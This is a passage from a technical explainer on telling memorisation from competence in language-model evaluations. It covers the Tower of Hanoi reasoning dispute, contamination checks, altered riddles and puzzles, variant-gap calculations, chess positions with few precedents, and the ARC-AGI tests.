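A critic argues in the LessWrong post *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper* that students also pass exams by memorising definitions and standard problems, and that nobody has shown any particular keystone set to be sufficient. The first point fits the physics novices who could name the conservation of energy but not apply it, so a definition is a weak keystone even for people. Mancoridis and colleagues partly answer this by adding correct classifications to the keystone, which improved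 later results only modestly. But they counted a concept as understood only if the model then got ten more questions right, and a model that is right 93% of the time would get ten in a row less than half the time. They also judged from examples that people who understood the concepts wouldn't make the models' mistakes, though human scores on the same tasks would be better evidence.

The failure rates are for models from 2024 and early 2025 and shouldn't be assumed to hold for current ones. The logical point still applies to current models. Nobody has catalogued the ways models misunderstand concepts, so an evaluator who wants to claim that a model can use a concept has to test its use directly, in each form the claim covers.

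### When a failure proves too little

The opposite mistake is to read a failed test as proof that the competence is missing. The best-known dispute over this began in June 2025, when *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), a paper from Apple, tested reasoning models on four puzzles that can be made larger without changing their rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves $n$ disks from one peg to another, one at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves. In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. The other two puzzles involved swapping rows of checkers and restacking blocks.

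The models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, had to write out every move, and a simulator checked the list. Beyond a certain puzzle size, accuracy fell to almost zero. Claude was nearly perfect with five disks, but the models began to fail at seven or eight. As the puzzles approached the size where accuracy collapsed, the models also reasoned for less time, although they were mostly well below their output limits. Supplying the solution algorithm in the prompt didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed generalisable problem-solving for such tasks.

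*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a widely shared reply to the Apple team, started as a joke. It credits Claude Opus with most of the writing, and The Decoder reported that it contained many errors and that Lawsen never meant it as a genuine rebuttal. But it was right about River Crossing. The puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs with a boat for three, and the Apple team had marked the models wrong for not finding one, so even a competent solver would have failed those items.

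Lawrence Chan, in *Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* (2025), reran the Tower of Hanoi test and read the output. With nine or more disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that the full list of moves would be too long, gave the correct algorithm, and then wrote an incorrect list without working it out. That explains the shorter reasoning, and an automatic checker records it as an ordinary failure. At 15 disks, the 32,767 moves would have exceeded the output limit.

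In a revised version, the Apple team dropped the impossible crossings and the towers of more than 12 disks. They kept their conclusion because the models had failed well inside the limits. With eight disks, the models typically made their first wrong move at about move 40 of 255. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) partly support this conclusion in a replication, *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, which removes the pressure on length, and the model still struggled at around eight disks.

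A steep fall in accuracy can also come from small slips alone. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, suppose that a model follows a suitable procedure but that tiny errors in how it attends to earlier text add up, and that it gives a wrong answer once the total passes a threshold. Accuracy on a task of length $c$ is then

$$a(c) = \Pr\!\left(\chi^2_q < \frac{q}{r c^2}\right),$$

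where $r$ is a noise rate, $q$ is roughly the number of ways to go wrong at a step, and $\chi^2_q$ is the sum of $q$ squared standard normal variables. For $q = 2$ this is $1 - e^{-1/(rc^2)}$. With an illustrative $r$ of 0.0001 and $c$ as the number of moves, the model would solve the Tower of Hanoi 92% of the time with six disks, 46% with seven and 14% with eight. Its method is the same throughout. The formula fitted most of the results from three models on eight tasks, with some systematic deviations and one complete failure.

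A sharp drop in performance as puzzles get more complex doesn't show that a model is pattern matching rather than reasoning, though it is often taken as evidence of that. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) found sharp drops on nine puzzles with a set of models that included GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. They expected genuine reasoning to degrade gradually and pattern matching to collapse. But their own arithmetic for the Tower of Hanoi shows that a small, constant error rate per move also produces a collapse, so the two can't be distinguished by the shape of the curve.

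Noise doesn't explain everything in the Apple results. Claude made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 disks but after move 100 with 10, and it failed a River Crossing problem that takes only 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that River Crossing solutions are rare on the web, which would point to recall. In the replication, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved crossings with 100 pairs and a boat for four, where each actor can travel with their own agent and the same pattern repeats. It did worst with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where the solver has to search for a safe order. Length was not the obstacle there, so this result is better evidence of a real limit than the failures on long Tower of Hanoi problems.

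The two sides also disagreed about tools. Lawsen asked several models for a program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks and reported very high accuracy, though from only a few trials. Chan argues that a sensible person would write a program too, and that what matters is the whole system, including its code interpreter. Shojaee and colleagues reply that the program is probably in the training data, so writing it is no evidence of understanding. They are right that this program could be template recall, but writing out a thousand moves by hand mostly tests bookkeeping, which is a different competence from understanding the puzzle.

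With enough support, models can also handle the bookkeeping. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. The system gave each model call the overall strategy and the current position, asked for one move, and corrected errors along the way. This result supports a claim about applying a given strategy step by step, but it doesn't show whether a model can find the strategy or keep track of the position unaided.

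Elicitation can therefore make a competent model fail through a tight output limit, a missing tool or an awkward answer format. Jiang and Zhai found this problem with Qwen3.5-27B. With reasoning on and a 24,000-token budget, the model was right on almost every answer it finished, but it ran out of tokens so often that it answered only 87.0% of the original prompts correctly. An evaluator who reports only one of these results omits either the model's skill or its reliability within the budget.

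### A claim written out in full

The example below fixes the ordering test by asking about people in the middle of the line, so that no single sentence contains the answer.

| Part of the claim | Content |
|---|---|
| Competence | The model can work out from comparisons between neighbours which of two people comes first in a line |
| Governing rule | If A is ahead of B and B is ahead of C, then A is ahead of C |
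| Permitted sizes | 8, 32, 128 or 512 people |
| Permitted wordings | Sentences in any order and stated in either direction, with familiar relation words or an invented pair that the prompt defines |
| Questions | Two people who are neither neighbours nor at an end. In a fifth of the problems a link between them is missing, and the right answer is "cannot tell" |
| Resources | The highest reasoning setting, 64,000 tokens per answer, one attempt, no code and no hints |
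| Scoring | 300 new problems at each size, each in two wordings. A problem counts as right only if both answers are right, and an unfinished answer counts as wrong |
| Error rate | At most 2% of problems at every size |

Getting thirteen or more problems wrong at any one size refutes the claim. If the true error rate were 2% at every size, this would happen by chance at one or more of the four sizes less than 5% of the time. Getting at most one problem wrong at each size supports the claim with 95% confidence. Any result in between requires testing on more problems.

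Before the test, the evaluator runs a program to confirm that every problem has exactly one right answer, and asks people to solve some of the smaller ones with pencil and paper. Afterwards, someone reads the failed answers to see whether the model made reasoning errors, ran out of tokens or refused. If it fails only by running out of tokens, the claim is still false as written, but a version with a higher token limit may be true. If nearly all the errors involve the invented words, the evaluator can test a narrower claim about familiar words on newly generated problems.

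## Checking what a model has seen and testing it on altered problems

To test a claim of competence, evaluators need problems that the model hasn't seen. Outsiders without access to the training data have to infer what the model has seen from its behaviour, and every method of doing so misses some of it. Evaluators can instead take a problem that the model has probably seen and change it so that recall and competence lead to different answers.

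### Asking a model to finish a test item

The most direct check is whether the model can complete a test problem from memory. An evaluator gives the model the first 60% of the words in a problem, has it generate the most probable continuation, and compares the result with the real ending. Anand (2026), in *How Much Is Left Matters*, cites a well-known finding by Wu and colleagues that Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems in MATH-500, a standard mathematics benchmark, word for word, but almost none of the problems that were newer than the model.

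However, a model can guess some endings without having seen the problem. Anand tried the check on seven small open models, using 30 problems from the February 2026 AIME, a school competition newer than all the models. Given the first 40% or 60% of the words, no model produced an exact ending. Given the first 80%, the models produced exact endings 6.2% of the time, because these problems often end in a short request such as "Find m+n". Under a looser rule that accepts near matches, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct seemed to have memorised 31.5% of the MATH-500 problems with at most eight words left to complete, but only 5.5% of those with at least 25 words left.

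Anand's remedy is to count an item only if models from other families can't finish it. The rate then falls from 22.6% to 11.4% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 8.0% to 1.6% for Olmo-3-7B-Instruct. But this also excludes items that every model has memorized. For example, *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models the first 40% of a famous riddle about an echo, and all nine completed it almost word for word.

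Exposure to test items can also raise a model's score even if the model can't recite them. *The Illusion of Reasoning* (2026) lists several ways this exposure can happen: a developer may reword test items before training on them, a model may be trained on another model's output, or the training data may include online discussions that rephrase the questions. According to the survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), distorted copies of test items can raise scores almost as much as clean data from the same domain. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that training a reasoning model on test items together with worked reasoning leaves hardly any evidence, even when the training is extensive. Some detection methods use the probability a model assigns to an item's text, but *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) describes those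 signals as weak in modern models and sensitive to small changes in wording.

One of Anand's models may be a case of hidden exposure. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which DeepSeek made by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B further, finished only 2.6% of the MATH-500 problems exactly. The further training may have removed the ability to reproduce the stored problems but kept the benefit of having seen them, or it may have removed both.

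More persistent questioning can reveal more of what a model has seen. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a check on a benchmark of 500 programming tasks from public software projects. For each task, GPT-5 received the description and the correct fix, then had 15 turns to get GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reveal details of them. All three reproduced a fix or specific task text for at least some tasks, and in one case Gemini needed only the task's identification code. Because GPT-5 could have leaked the answers, another model checked the strongest cases for leaks. These cases are good evidence of exposure, but they don't show how much of a model's score depends on it.

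Some tasks in the same benchmark accidentally check what a model has already seen. Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 hadn't solved reliably and found serious faults in 59.4% of them, such as hidden tests that require a function name missing from the description. GPT-5.2 nevertheless solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Its chain of thought for one of them referred to the software release that introduced the option the hidden tests required. Recall is a likely explanation when a model solves a task that leaves out information it needs.

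### Stored facts that a model can't retrieve directly

A model may have seen something even if it can't produce it on request. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026), a study from Google and the Technion in Israel, used 2,150 facts from Wikipedia to test separately what a model has stored and what it can retrieve. To test storage, the researchers gave the model the article's text up to the point where the fact appears and asked it to supply the fact. To test retrieval, they asked four questions without the article, two asking for one part of the fact and two asking for the other. For example, a model may be able to answer where the band Oasis played its first gig but not which famous band first played at the Boardwalk club.

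GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but without reasoning first, they failed to retrieve between a quarter and a third of them. By reasoning, models designed to do so recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't retrieve directly, compared with at most 20% of the facts they hadn't stored. None of these facts takes several steps to work out, so reasoning probably helped the models find facts they had already stored.

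An evaluator who asks a model for a test item once, with reasoning switched off, may therefore wrongly conclude that the model wasn't trained on it. A higher score with reasoning also isn't by itself evidence that the model worked the answer out, since the extra text may have helped it recall the answer. Calderon and colleagues studied single facts, so their results don't establish whether models recall whole solution methods in the same way.

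### Comparing old problems with new ones

Evaluators can look for signs of exposure without testing a model's memory directly by comparing its scores on problems from before and after its training cutoff, the date of its newest training data. A sudden drop at the cutoff suggests that having seen the earlier problems helped the model. But one year's competition may be harder than the last, and a developer may add newer material in later rounds of training. A new problem may also closely resemble an older one. Anand notes that the competition archive MathArena found similar versions of several AIME 2025 problems that were online before the contest.

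Writing new problems gives more control if people confirm that the new problems are no harder than the old ones. Hu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Memorization*, did this with xiehouyu, two-part Chinese sayings whose first half works as a riddle. "Confucius moves house" suggests "nothing but books", and because the words for "book" and "lose" sound the same, the intended answer is "nothing but losing". Linguistics students wrote new sayings based on puns of this kind, and 243 passed a review. More than 100 native speakers, choosing from four options, were right on 71.5% of the rare sayings from a dictionary and 68.6% of the new ones, a gap of only 2.9 points.

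| Solver | Rare existing sayings (%) | New sayings (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 71.5 | 68.6 | 2.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.4 | 92.6 | −0.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.1 | 83.9 | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.2 | 72.3 | 7.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 92.4 | 71.1 | 21.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 95.8 | 64.9 | 30.9 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 83.7 | 45.0 | 38.6 |

Six frontier models from Chinese companies had an average gap of 23.6 points, compared with 5.1 for six from American companies. The most likely reason is that the Chinese models were trained on far more Chinese text, including rare sayings, although the models in the two groups also differ in size and openness. The Chinese models also wrote 40.6% more tokens on the new sayings than on the rare ones, while the American models wrote 1.8% more.

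A small gap doesn't rule out memorisation because, as Hu and colleagues point out, a model that has memorised the old sayings and can also solve new ones will show no gap. Most of the new sayings were also variations on old ones. In one existing saying a nephew holds up a lantern for his uncle, and in the new version he holds a shield, but both depend on the words for "uncle" and "old" sounding alike. A model that has memorised the old pun will find the new one easier, so these gaps may understate its reliance on memory. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the stronger evidence of competence is its accuracy on the new sayings, which is 24 points above that of native speakers.

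### Looking in the training data

When developers publish their training data, anyone can search it for test items. Anand searched the training data of OLMo 2, a fully open model, for 15 consecutive words from the middle of each MATH-500 problem that was long enough, and found a match for 183 of 346 problems. But whether a problem appeared there didn't predict whether the successor model, Olmo 3, could recite it. Olmo 3's developers had removed the benchmark from the later stages of training. The model came close to finishing one of the 28 problems that also appeared in a large collection of ordinary web text. It also came close on 16 of the 163 that appeared in neither place, probably by guessing the endings.

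A text search can establish that a document was present, but not whether it affected a particular answer. Influence estimates address that question by asking how the probability of the answer would change if the document had counted for slightly more in training. Retraining the model for every document would cost far too much, so researchers use an approximation. For an answer $y$ and a training document $z$, the estimated influence is

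$$I(z, y) = \nabla \log p(y)^{\top} \, H^{-1} \, \nabla \log p(z).$$

The gradient $\nabla \log p(z)$ is the direction in which a small change to the weights makes the document more likely, and $\nabla \log p(y)$ is the same for the answer. The matrix $H$ describes how sharply the training error curves around the final weights. Multiplying the document's gradient by the inverse of $H$ gives the change in the weights from emphasizing the document more in training. The influence is large and positive if that change would make the answer much more likely.

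Someone then has to read the most influential documents. If they contain the answer itself, that points to verbatim recall. If they contain solutions to similar problems, the model may have recalled a template or learned a general rule from those examples. The approximation also holds only for small changes, and it can miss the influence of a million documents that each contributed a little to the answer. Since the method requires the weights and the training data, outsiders can't use it on most frontier models.

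### What a change to a problem predicts

Altered problems test how a model uses what it has seen, so an evaluator doesn't need to know exactly what that was. The result is informative only if a model relying on recall would perform differently from a competent one, which depends on how the problem is altered.

| Change to a familiar problem | Verbatim recall predicts | Template recall predicts | Competence predicts |
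|---|---|---|---|
| New names or wording, same answer | Failure if the new wording no longer brings back the stored answer | Success if the pattern is still recognisable | Success |
| New numbers, same method | The old answer | The correct new answer | The correct new answer |
| A small edit that makes the old method wrong | The old answer | An answer from the old method | A switch to a suitable method |

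Changing names or numbers can therefore expose verbatim recall, but it is poor at separating template recall from competence. This limits what early tests of this kind could establish. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known one, *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), which changed the numbers in school problems from GSM8K and added irrelevant statements. Both changes lowered the accuracy of models at the time. Irrelevant statements make a problem harder to read as well as less familiar, so adding them tests something different from changing the numbers.

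The most informative change to a problem is one that makes the original method fail, especially if the evaluator also reads the model's wrong answers. A model that gives the original problem's answer has very likely recalled it, while an arithmetic mistake reveals little about recall.

### Calculating the variant gap

The variant gap is accuracy on the original problems minus accuracy on the altered ones. Suppose a model scores 90% on the originals and 70% on the altered versions, a gap of 20 points. The changes may have made the problems harder for everyone, so people take both sets too and fall from 88% to 80%. The model's excess drop is

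$$(90 - 70) - (88 - 80) = 12 \text{ points}.$$

The same comparison is possible in log-odds. If accuracy is $p$, the odds of a right answer are $p/(1-p)$, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number:

$$\text{model: } \ln\frac{0.90}{0.10} - \ln\frac{0.70}{0.30} = 2.197 - 0.847 = 1.350$$

$$\text{people: } \ln\frac{0.88}{0.12} - \ln\frac{0.80}{0.20} = 1.992 - 1.386 = 0.606$$

The excess drop is 0.744. The model's odds of being right fell by a factor of 3.9 and people's by a factor of 1.8. If the model's odds had fallen only as much as people's, it would have scored about 83% on the altered problems instead of 70%.

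In this example both scales lead to the same conclusion, but they can lead to different ones when accuracy is near 100%. If a second model falls from 99% to 91%, it loses 8 points, just as people do, so its excess drop in points is zero. But it makes nine times as many errors as before, while people make less than twice as many, and its log-odds fall by 2.28, nearly four times the human figure. The difference doesn't show up on the point scale because a model at 99% starts with only one point of error.

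On the Chinese sayings, for example, MiniMax-M2.5 lost more percentage points than DeepSeek-V3.2, but DeepSeek lost more in log-odds (2.51 against 1.84) because it had started so close to 100%. Which model relied more on memory therefore depends on the scale.

Log-odds are very sensitive to single errors when scores are near 100%. On a 100-item test, one more error takes a score from 99% to 98% and lowers the log-odds by 0.70, which is more than the human drop in the example. At 100% the log-odds are infinite. Using log-odds to compare drops also requires assuming that a harder set of problems divides everyone's odds by the same factor, which may not be true. Evaluators should give both figures along with the number of right and wrong answers.

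Sample size also matters. If each of the four percentages in the first example came from 100 independent answers, the 95% margin of error on the 12-point excess would be about 15 points, so the excess could easily be due to chance. With 400 answers per percentage, the margin would be about 7 points.

### Riddles with the trick removed

Fascendini and colleagues collected 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each so that the plain reading became correct. In one riddle, a cowboy arrives on Sunday, stays one night and leaves on Sunday, which is possible because his horse is called Sunday. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so "Sunday" is just the day of the week. Nine models answered every item ten times, and 100 adults each answered three original riddles and three altered versions.

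The models answered 84.9% of the riddles correctly but 50.7% of the look-alikes. People answered 50.5% of the riddles and 80.5% of the look-alikes correctly. Of the models' wrong answers to look-alikes, 90.8% involved looking for a trick.

| Model | Riddles it could finish almost word for word (%) | Right on riddles (%) | Right on look-alikes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43 | 97.7 | 34.6 |
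| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43 | 96.0 | 86.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 | 94.3 | 47.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 30 | 86.0 | 43.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10 | 74.8 | 57.4 |

The study also links the errors to prior exposure to the riddles. The better a model could complete a riddle from its first 40%, the more likely it was to solve that riddle and the less likely it was to solve the look-alike. General difficulty can't easily explain why remembering a riddle helps with the original but hurts with the look-alike. But memorizing a riddle doesn't always lead to the error. Gemini 3.1 Pro could recite as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 and still answered 86% of the look-alikes correctly.

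One objection is that the look-alikes are easy to misread. Someone who asks how a boat full of people can have more than one person aboard seems to want a clever answer, and a helpful solver might supply one. Fascendini and colleagues partly allowed for this by accepting alternative answers that made logical sense, and most people weren't misled. However, each person saw a mixture of riddles and look-alikes and could notice that some had no trick, whereas the models were given each item separately. An evaluator could test this explanation by telling both people and models that some of the questions are ordinary.

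The models also had to give one answer with a one-sentence explanation, and the study reports that none used extended reasoning, so the result is about quick answers. Gemini may be an exception, because it ran on default settings, and Calderon and colleagues note that Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 models reason by default. That might help explain Gemini 3.1 Pro's score, although Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 47.0% under the same conditions.

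### Puzzles made trivial

Malek and colleagues used logic puzzles to distinguish memory from competence, and included an extra control. In one well-known puzzle, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both change to the third colour. The task is to work out whether all the chameleons can end up the same colour. They can't, because the three counts always have different remainders when divided by 3. The remainders start as 1, 0 and 2. Each meeting lowers two counts by one and raises the other by two, which changes all three remainders in the same way, so they stay different. If all the chameleons were one colour, the other two counts would both be zero and have equal remainders.

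The altered version starts with 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so every purple chameleon can meet a yellow one, and all of them turn maroon. The answer changes from no to yes, and the puzzle becomes much easier.

Across 97 puzzles, every model did worse on the trivial versions than on the originals. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 93.8% to 62.9%, OpenAI's o3 from 87.6% to 74.2% and GPT-4o from 75.3% to 19.6%. These models date from 2024 and 2025. Human graders found that about a fifth of Gemini 2.5 Pro's and o1's answers to the trivial versions were wrong and nearly identical to the solution to the original puzzle. Some correct answers were also poor. For example, o1 answered "yes" to the chameleon puzzle on the grounds that the usual proof of impossibility no longer worked, but it didn't find a way to do it.

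For 64 puzzles with simple answers, the trivial puzzle also had a reworded version. In one, the chameleons became fans of three football clubs, but the logic stayed the same. If a model fails only because the familiar text makes it recall the wrong solution, rewording should restore its score.

| Model | Original puzzle (%) | Trivial version (%) | Trivial version, reworded (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
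| o3 | 73 | 75 | 80 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80 | 67 | 73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72 | 55 | 66 |
| o1 | 77 | 50 | 59 |
| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 | 52 |

Rewording helped every model, so the familiar text was part of the problem. It recovered 19 of the 25 points that GPT-4o had lost, but only 9 of the 27 that o1 had lost. Models may still have recognized the chameleon puzzle's structure in the version about football fans, which would be template recall. Some trivial versions may also have been less obvious than Malek and colleagues intended, and testing people on them would help to settle that.

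### New automata and the problem of difficulty

A large gap can be misleading if the new problems are harder. In *Beyond Memorization*, Shelat, Raval and colleagues (2026) asked models to design deterministic finite automata. These are imaginary machines that read a string one letter at a time, move between a fixed number of states, and accept or reject the string at the end. The benchmark has 90 problems from public sources and 180 new ones. Sixty of the new problems were written by hand to combine several constraints, and a program generated the other 120 from random machines.

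| Model | Public problems (%) | New problems (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 89.5 | 59.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.0 | 29.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 84.2 | 20.7 |

Shelat and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to memorisation and illustrate this with two problems. All three models could solve the familiar one, building a machine that accepts strings of *a*s and *b*s whose third-to-last letter is *a*, but none could build one that requires the fourth-to-last letter to be *a* and forbids *bb* anywhere before an *a*. However, the new problem also requires a larger machine, with at least 17 states compared with 8, so small slips alone would cause more failures, as with taller Towers of Hanoi.

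Two further details weaken the case for memorisation. The published test script limits each answer to 4,000 tokens, which could cut off answers that involve large machines. When prompted to try four standard construction methods, Gemini 2.5 Flash also raised its score on the new problems from 29.3% to 54.0%, so much of its failure came from how it was prompted rather than from a missing skill. To isolate the effect of familiarity, an evaluator could compare public and new problems that need the same number of states, and have computer science students solve both.

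Models in the study also received hints after they failed. On easy problems, a list of strings the machine had misjudged was enough to fix 57% to 85% of the failures. On the hardest ones, 39% to 54% remained unsolved even after the last hint, which could name the exact error. This is better evidence of a real limit than the overall gap, although the size of the machines may have contributed here too.

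### Altered problems after publication

Once an altered set is public, later models can learn it. The riddle study prints all 30 pairs with their answers, and the trivial puzzles are online. A future model that does well on them may have learned that riddles sometimes have no trick, or it may have memorized these particular puzzles. To tell which, an evaluator would have to change the puzzles again, for example by giving the cowboy a different trick.

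Replacing a public test set with a newer one carries risks too. When OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro, where its probes had found fewer and milder signs of exposure. OpenAI later audited SWE-Bench Pro and estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken. Competent models fail broken tasks, so if the older set has fewer of them, the resulting drop in scores on the newer set will look like a variant gap.

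Keeping the problems private delays exposure but makes it harder for outsiders to find mistakes in them. A program that generates new problems for each test keeps particular answers from leaking, and outsiders can inspect it. However, the generated problems all follow the same rules, and developers can train a model on thousands of examples from the same program. A good score would then be evidence of how the model handles that family of problems, but weak evidence of how it handles rules it hasn't practised.

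## Testing whether a skill carries over to unfamiliar rules and settings

To find out how far a skill extends, an evaluator has to test it under rules and in settings the model hasn't practised. Transfer distance is how much the test setting differs from those in which the model learned the skill. The evaluator has to increase this distance without making the problems harder, because harder problems would lower even a fully competent solver's score.

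### Raising the distance without raising the difficulty

Base nine uses only the digits 0 to 8, and the second digit from the right counts nines instead of tens. In ordinary arithmetic, 27 + 36 is 63. In base nine it is 64, because 7 + 6 is thirteen, which is one nine with four left over. Both additions use two-digit numbers and need one carry, so they take the same number of steps. A model that answers 63 to the base-nine question has probably used ordinary addition.

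The evaluator can go further by replacing the digits with invented symbols, and then replacing addition with an invented operation that the prompt defines. Evaluators should change one thing at a time, because if the subject, format and purpose all change together, they can't tell which change lowered the score.

Two problems with the same number of steps can differ in difficulty. Most people know 7 + 6 by heart in base ten but have to work it out in base nine. Testing people who have had time to practise the new rules gives some idea of how much extra effort those rules require. It also helps to ask the model which number follows 28 in base nine. The answer is 30, and a model that gets this wrong has misunderstood the rule, so its sums are weak evidence of whether its skill at addition transfers.

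### Chess positions with few precedents

Chess offers a way to grade familiarity without access to a model's training data, because public databases record how often players have reached a position. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, built three sets of 500 positions each:

- Familiar positions appear at least 1,000 times in a database of more than 2.7 million games between strong players.
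- Intermediate positions come from ten random legal moves by each side, starting from the normal set-up. None of them is in the database, but they still resemble ordinary openings.
- Novel positions have both kings and up to ten other pieces a side on random squares. They obey the rules of chess but would hardly ever arise in a real game.

Chase and Simon's random boards tested only memory. Here the rules of chess still determine which moves are legal and which are good, so a competent solver can reason from the rules to look for a good move.

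Each model received the position as a line of text and had to give its best move. Stockfish, a chess engine far stronger than any person, then measured how much the move had damaged the player's position. The unit is the centipawn, a hundredth of the value of a pawn, and the loss from a move is

$$\ell = \min\big(\max(0,\ e_{\text{before}} - e_{\text{after}}),\ 1000\big),$$

where $e$ is the engine's evaluation from the player's side. A loss below 10 is about as good as the engine's own choice, and a loss well above 100 is a blunder. An illegal move counts as 1,000. The table gives average losses, with some of the GPT-5 figures calculated from the study's overall averages and percentage changes.

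| Model | Familiar | Intermediate | Novel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, minimal reasoning | 14 | 207 | 729 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, extended reasoning off | 35 | 434 | 830 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 51 | 493 | 846 |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 12 | 72 | 299 |

Every model got worse as precedents became rarer. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning did no better on novel positions than a program choosing legal moves at random, even when Pleiss and colleagues counted only legal moves.

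The size of the decline doesn't show whether unfamiliarity or difficulty caused it. Pleiss and colleagues also tested Leela Chess Zero, a neural network that learned chess by playing against itself and had never seen a human game. Its average loss ranged from 3.9 to 53.7 across the three sets, a nearly 14-fold spread, compared with 16-fold for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. Random boards may contain more chances for serious mistakes, and they are unusual for Leela too, so either factor could explain the spread.

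Illegal moves are better evidence, because the rules are the same in every position. Gemini 3 Flash proposed an illegal move in 0.2% of familiar positions, 8.2% of intermediate ones and 51.6% of novel ones. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 were 2.2%, 17.0% and 72.0%. A length limit caused some of Claude's failures by cutting off 200 of its 500 responses to novel positions, but it still failed in 54.3% of the other 300. Leela played no illegal moves.

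Even this comparison doesn't quite hold difficulty constant. In one of the study's novel positions, White's king is in check, and both GPT-3.5 and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning proposed moves that left it there. Scattered pieces probably give check more often than pieces in an opening do, and a check leaves fewer legal moves and more to verify. Pleiss and colleagues suggest matching rare positions with common ones on material and number of legal moves. They also didn't test human players, though a club player would be unlikely to break the rules in half of all novel positions.

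With moderate reasoning, GPT-5's average loss fell by 77% on familiar positions, 85% on intermediate ones and 65% on novel ones. It used about 3,400 tokens for a familiar position and 17,000 for a novel one. Pleiss and colleagues divide the percentage improvement by the tokens used, which gives 22.5% per thousand tokens for familiar positions and 3.8% for novel ones. They suggest that reasoning mainly amplifies memorisation. But an improvement can't exceed 100%, so any position that needs five times as much reasoning will score badly on this measure. The theory also doesn't explain why the percentage improvement was largest on intermediate positions that were missing from the database.

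Progress across GPT generations was also uneven. The percentages below show how much the average loss fell from one model to the next.

| Step | Familiar | Intermediate | Novel |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o | 70.7 | 35.2 | 9.1 |
| GPT-4o to GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 69.9 | 10.8 | 5.7 |

This table leaves out reasoning, which was the main change between GPT-4o and GPT-5. Without reasoning, newer models seem to have mostly got better at what they already knew. With moderate reasoning, GPT-5's loss on novel positions was about two-thirds lower than GPT-4o's. The study is therefore good evidence that models that answered immediately in 2025 and early 2026 relied heavily on familiar patterns. It is much weaker evidence about models that reason first, and it includes none of the frontier models from late 2026.

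### Intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills

In the chess study, the rules were familiar and only the positions were new. François Chollet, the AI researcher behind the ARC-AGI tests, wanted to measure how well a system learns rules it has never met. He argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill alone is a poor measure of intelligence, since a developer can buy skill at almost any one task with enough practice or built-in knowledge. He defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. Without its weights and technical machinery, his formula is roughly

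$$\text{intelligence} \approx \text{average over tasks of}\ \frac{\text{skill reached} \times \text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}.$$

Generalisation difficulty is how far a task goes beyond what practice on it covers. Priors are the relevant knowledge a system has before it starts, and experience is the information it takes in while learning.

Suppose two systems start with 10 units of relevant knowledge and reach the same skill on a task, but one needs 10 units of experience and the other needs 90. If intelligence is skill divided by the sum of prior knowledge and experience, the denominators are 20 and 100, so the quick learner scores five times as high on this task. But if its developer had secretly given it 90 units of relevant knowledge instead of 10, its denominator would also be 100, and the two systems would score the same. For frontier models, outsiders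 can usually measure the experience but not the prior knowledge.

The ARC-AGI tests are designed to require only a few basic notions that every solver already has, such as objects, counting and symmetry. In ARC-AGI-1 and the harder ARC-AGI-2, each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. A rule might be that every shape falls until it hits a wall and takes on the wall's colour. Each task has its own rule, so remembering another task's answer doesn't help.

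ARC-AGI-3, which appeared in March 2026, consists of small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to experiment to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. A model's score depends on how many actions it takes compared with people, so it reflects how much experience the model needs. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, originally used the second-best human player as the standard for each level. Its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that this gave luck too large a role, and the standard is now the median player who finished the level.

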